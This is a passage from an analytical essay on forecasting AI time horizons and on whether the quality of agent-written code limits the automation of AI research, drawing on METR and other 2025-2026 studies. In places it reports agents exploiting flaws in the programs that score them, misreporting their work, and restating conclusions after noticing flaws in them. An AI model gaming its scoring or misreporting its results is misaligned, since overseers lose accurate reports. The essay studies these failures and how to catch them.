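Some critics think no correction can fix these forecasts. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, argues that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. The essay also expresses doubt that progress on simple, checkable tasks reveals when AI will gain transformative abilities, and compares forecasting from such tasks to predicting the Moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

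One reader replied that the trend is an empirical regularity and doesn't need a theory behind it. Researchers also don't know exactly why scaling laws hold, but they still use them to describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers add computing power. Another reader thought the evidence from other domains made doubling times of a few months more believable, but was almost no help in estimating the current level of the abilities that matter. That is a good reason to trust horizon forecasts more for the rate of progress than for the dates they predict.

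Moss found that steady and accelerating curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different dates for reaching long horizons. Moss used a 50% horizon of 125 years as a possible threshold for an Automated Coder. The average date for reaching it was July 2032 with steady growth and December 2029 with one of the accelerating curves.

Very long horizons may not be very meaningful either. Cotra points out that people normally split projects that take many months into smaller pieces. If agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably and other agents can divide up the work, they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it worked even partly, a required horizon of ten years would be much too high, and correcting the horizon would matter less than finding out how well agents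 delegate.

Lifland argues in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that people have to act on some forecast anyway. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting that the career will still exist afterwards. This justifies forecasting from weak evidence, but it doesn't make the horizon a better input than uplift or revenue.

### Forecasters who guessed too low

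In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least one attempt. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. The second-hand report of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra is well above Cotra's first median forecast and well below the revised one, though METR had changed its task suite by then.

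Other forecasters have erred in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. By spring 2026, new models had far exceeded the expectations in Redwood Research's article on easily checked software tasks. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. In their August update, the uplift to AI research was much further behind the scenario than most other measures, but by November they estimated that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of it.

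Most of the surprises in early 2026 concerned test-scored work. They are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow growth in test horizons, but they don't show whether merge horizons grew as fast.

The acceleration at Anthropic could be more informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because training compute is the other input. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If compute and labour matter equally, the labour speedup must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour must speed up tenfold, close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff report.

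If the acceleration is real, it already includes the effect of bad code, because broken experiments and time spent on repairs would have slowed progress. An estimate based on it wouldn't need a separate discount for maintainers' standards. But the estimate depends on Anthropic's benchmark index reflecting real progress, and on evidence that outsiders can't see.

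## Does code quality matter for automating AI research?

Untidy code alone probably won't delay the automation of AI research, because researchers throw much of their code away and agents can rewrite the rest. Unnoticed errors are a greater risk, and weak research judgment looks like the greatest. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, which suggests that poor code hasn't cancelled the gains from AI there, but people still check the work and choose what to try.

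### Three meanings of quality

Code quality can mean style, correctness that tests don't check, or research judgment. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new training method beats an old one. It writes a script, runs it and reports that the new method is 3% better.

| Meaning | Example of a fault | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The script copies 300 lines that already exist elsewhere in the project | None |
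| Hidden correctness | The test data include examples the model trained on | The script runs normally, but the 3% is wrong |
| Research judgment | The agent tuned the new method carefully and left the old one on its default settings | The code does what the agent intended, but the comparison is unfair |

The maintainers in METR's March 2026 study judged style and correctness. They had little reason to judge research decisions, because someone else had already chosen which bug to fix. Their standard may therefore be too strict about style for research code and too lenient about research decisions.

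The time horizon could shrink much less if research teams are less strict about style than maintainers. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate of 58% shortens the horizon about ninefold (with b at 0.84). If half of their rejections were about style alone and a research team ignored style, the team would accept 79%, and the horizon would shrink less than twofold.

### The case that quality matters little

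Researchers run a lot of code once and never open it again. Suppose an agent can write a quick version of an experiment in one hour or a careful version in two, and replacing a quick version later takes three hours. If the team keeps only 20 of 100 experiments, writing them all quickly and replacing those 20 takes 160 agent-hours, while writing them all carefully takes 200. The quick approach takes less time as long as the team keeps fewer than a third of its experiments.

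A program can also check many research results, such as training loss (a model's prediction error during training) or the speed of a training run, without anyone reading the code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several tasks that can be checked this way and on which agents have beaten human experts, including improving the training of small language models.

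METR suggested in its August 2025 study that documentation and formatting could matter less for AI agents than for people, because agents have memorized knowledge and better short-term memory, type faster and cost less. It considered this possibility somewhat unlikely.

Agents also fix some of their own mistakes quickly. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 times that Claude wrote code for a project written entirely by AI. In 15 of them, Claude introduced an error and corrected it before committing the code. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the code itself, and three were failures to update the tests. But the study counted only errors that were found, so it can't show how many remained.

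### The case that quality matters

The systems that train models and run them for users are large, and companies keep building on them for years. A bad design decision in one of these systems affects everyone who works on it later, including agents. Carlini's agents had this problem with their compiler, where late fixes kept breaking working features. OpenAI's agents had their lowest published success rate, 25%, on code for serving models.

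Kwa considered what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code would mean if AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code. Under the assumptions Kwa finds plausible, staff would write low-stakes code 9 to 45 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2 to 4 times as fast. The total number of lines would then greatly overstate progress on the most important systems.

Some of the extra code may also be longer than necessary or barely useful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the estimated gain in researchers' productivity to about twofold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old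 level.

A silent bug can do more damage than untidy code because it can make a failed idea look like a success. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas, of which 10 work, and bugs make 5% of the failures look successful. On average, the team will see 14.5 apparent successes, of which 4.5 (31%) are false. If agents let the team test 1,000 ideas, many of them unlikely to work, and 20 work, the same bug rate produces 49 false successes, or 71% of the apparent successes.

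Cheap labour can also help catch false successes. If an agent repeats each apparent success with freshly written code that has an independent 5% chance of a misleading bug, only two or three of the 49 false successes will survive. But two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, and rewriting the experiment won't help if the bug is in a data-processing tool that both versions use.

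### How well do automatic checks catch hidden errors?

The most direct test comes from astrophysics. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) built a system in which agents write tools to analyse X-ray data from a space telescope. Automatic checks first run each tool's tests twice and search for phrases that often accompany invented results. A model from a different company than the model that wrote the tool then reviews the code.

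Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools. The automatic checks caught only 18, so the tests alone would have been a poor safeguard. A second model, acting as reviewer, caught all but one of the remaining 47 without a human reading the code.

The reviewing model also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. If each attempt had an independent 42% chance of approval, a correct tool would need 2.4 attempts on average. That is practical, since one of Zhou's analyses, for which agents wrote or extended seven tools, took seven hours and cost $55 in model use. However, planted defects may be easier to spot than agents' own mistakes, and the results may not apply to machine-learning code.

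The same analysis shows a kind of error that such checks can miss. The system measured the polarization of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star, and compared 14 quantities with published values. All agreed within three standard errors, but all ten that described polarization strength were too low. The system reported this pattern but didn't find its cause. Researchers on a related project traced it to how the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections.

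Studies of other agents also found faults behind results that looked fine. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 attempts to repair security-related code. *RIDAR* (2026) used AI agents to look for breaches of research integrity, such as misreporting the work done. It found an average of 17.6 breaches per run when the agents being checked carried out a whole research project, compared with 7.2 on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The difference doesn't prove that agents are more careless on open-ended work, because a whole project gives them more to report and so more chances to misreport.

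### Who checks the work?

If agents produce much more research than people can read, checking it could limit progress even when most of the work is good. METR staff explored this in a game in early 2026, described in *We spent 2 hours working in the future* (Kwa, 2026). A manager and two researchers planned their current work as if they had agents with a 200-hour time horizon. The imaginary agents succeeded on half of well-specified 200-hour tasks and 80% of 40-hour tasks. Kwa decided how well they did on work that was harder to check.

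The players simulated two working days. Most estimated that they got three to five times as much done as they would have with the agents of February 2026. They no longer spent much time writing code. They spent their time checking the agents' work on tasks near the limit of the agents' ability, and understanding the results on easier tasks.

Kwa expects the most valuable output from imperfect agents to be evidence that their code meets its specification. This evidence could include tests, notes showing where the code implements each part of the design, and in extreme cases a mathematical proof. So documentation could become more important as agents write more of the code, even if the agents don't need it.

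Kwa also sketched a future METR project that would take about 42 days but need only eight hours of agent work. The rest of the time would go to running experiments, collecting data from people and waiting for reviews. Making the code tidier would save little time. But if someone found a bug after the five-day test of public models, the team might have to repeat the whole test, even if an agent could fix the bug in minutes. As writing code gets faster, the time lost to hidden errors grows relative to the time spent coding.

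The exercise is only weak evidence about future productivity, because the players were guessing what the agents would achieve. Its result, taken at face value, was that a time horizon about 17 times as long made people three times as productive. If the same relationship held in reverse, the sevenfold reduction in time horizon that METR found under maintainer review would cut an agent's contribution to speed by about half.

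Agents' work is easier to check when they leave a complete record, but they often don't. *Beyond the Text* (2026) tried to audit 188 code repositories produced by research agents and found that 79 lacked the data or trained model needed to check them. But checking can take little effort when agents keep honest notes. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports four incidents in which research agents exploited flaws in how a program scored their work. In two of them, the agents' reports described the exploit before the operator found it in the scores.

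### Is research judgment the real limit?

Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering for a research project but could not choose a convincing way to answer its research question. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. The original authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

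The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

More review didn't solve the problem. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach, and stronger models have since come out. Even so, neither paper was close to acceptance, and better code would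 not have changed that.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness across eight combinations of model and scaffold. The researchers gave each combination 100 research tasks drawn from published science and used an AI judge, which they had compared with human experts, to label failures in the 800 runs. The most common failure, in 82.5% of the analyses according to Zhou, was that an agent noticed a flaw in its work and reported the original conclusion anyway.

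Agents can respond well when the criticism concerns interpretation. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the code for five AI-written drafts and reproduced all the reported numbers, but mainly criticized how the drafts interpreted them. One draft presented an improvement as meaningful even though random inputs produced changes just as large. Its revised version described the improvement as "not established". The agents accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 criticisms in full and the other 11 in part. However, rewriting a conclusion is easier than finding a better research direction.

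Cheap agents could make up for some poor judgment by trying more ideas, which works best when the experiments are also cheap. If a good researcher finds one useful idea in ten and an agent finds one in fifty, the agent needs five times as many experiments for each success. Even free labour doesn't help much if every experiment takes a week on thousands of chips.

Models' weak judgment is also less of a problem while researchers choose the questions and agents do the coding, so progress can speed up long before the whole process is automated. In April 2026, Anthropic described its own acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted by Kwa). Results on METR's newer judgment tasks suggest that models are improving at judgment too, but they don't show how soon models could do this work alone.

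### What the acceleration at Anthropic implies

METR's assessment of Anthropic offers a test of these arguments at a company that already relies heavily on agents. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared the pace of improvement after October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

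| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers could mean Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. It could also mean Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies. The first row reflects both the index and METR's judgment, which drew partly on evidence METR couldn't publish.

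METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that one researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

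If METR is right, any harm from poor code has been smaller than the benefit of using AI. This is strong evidence that AI-written code is good enough to speed up research at least somewhat.

The acceleration doesn't show that the code is good. Suppose AI triples the number of experiments that staff run, but bugs ruin a third of them. The number of useful experiments still doubles. A company whose agents made no mistakes but only doubled the number of experiments would improve at the same pace. Only the first company could go faster by fixing its code.

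People may also be catching many of the faults. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Code that is good enough when experienced researchers choose the experiments and inspect the results might not be good enough if agents did everything. Some problems may also take longer than a year to appear, such as a training system becoming harder to change.

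METR also acknowledged that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much, so the estimate doesn't show that models are improving equally fast at choosing research questions.

METR said it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered code quality or how much time staff spend on repairs. Anthropic could publish the share of experiments it repeats because of bugs, and the hours its staff spend checking and repairing agents' code, without describing how it trains its models.
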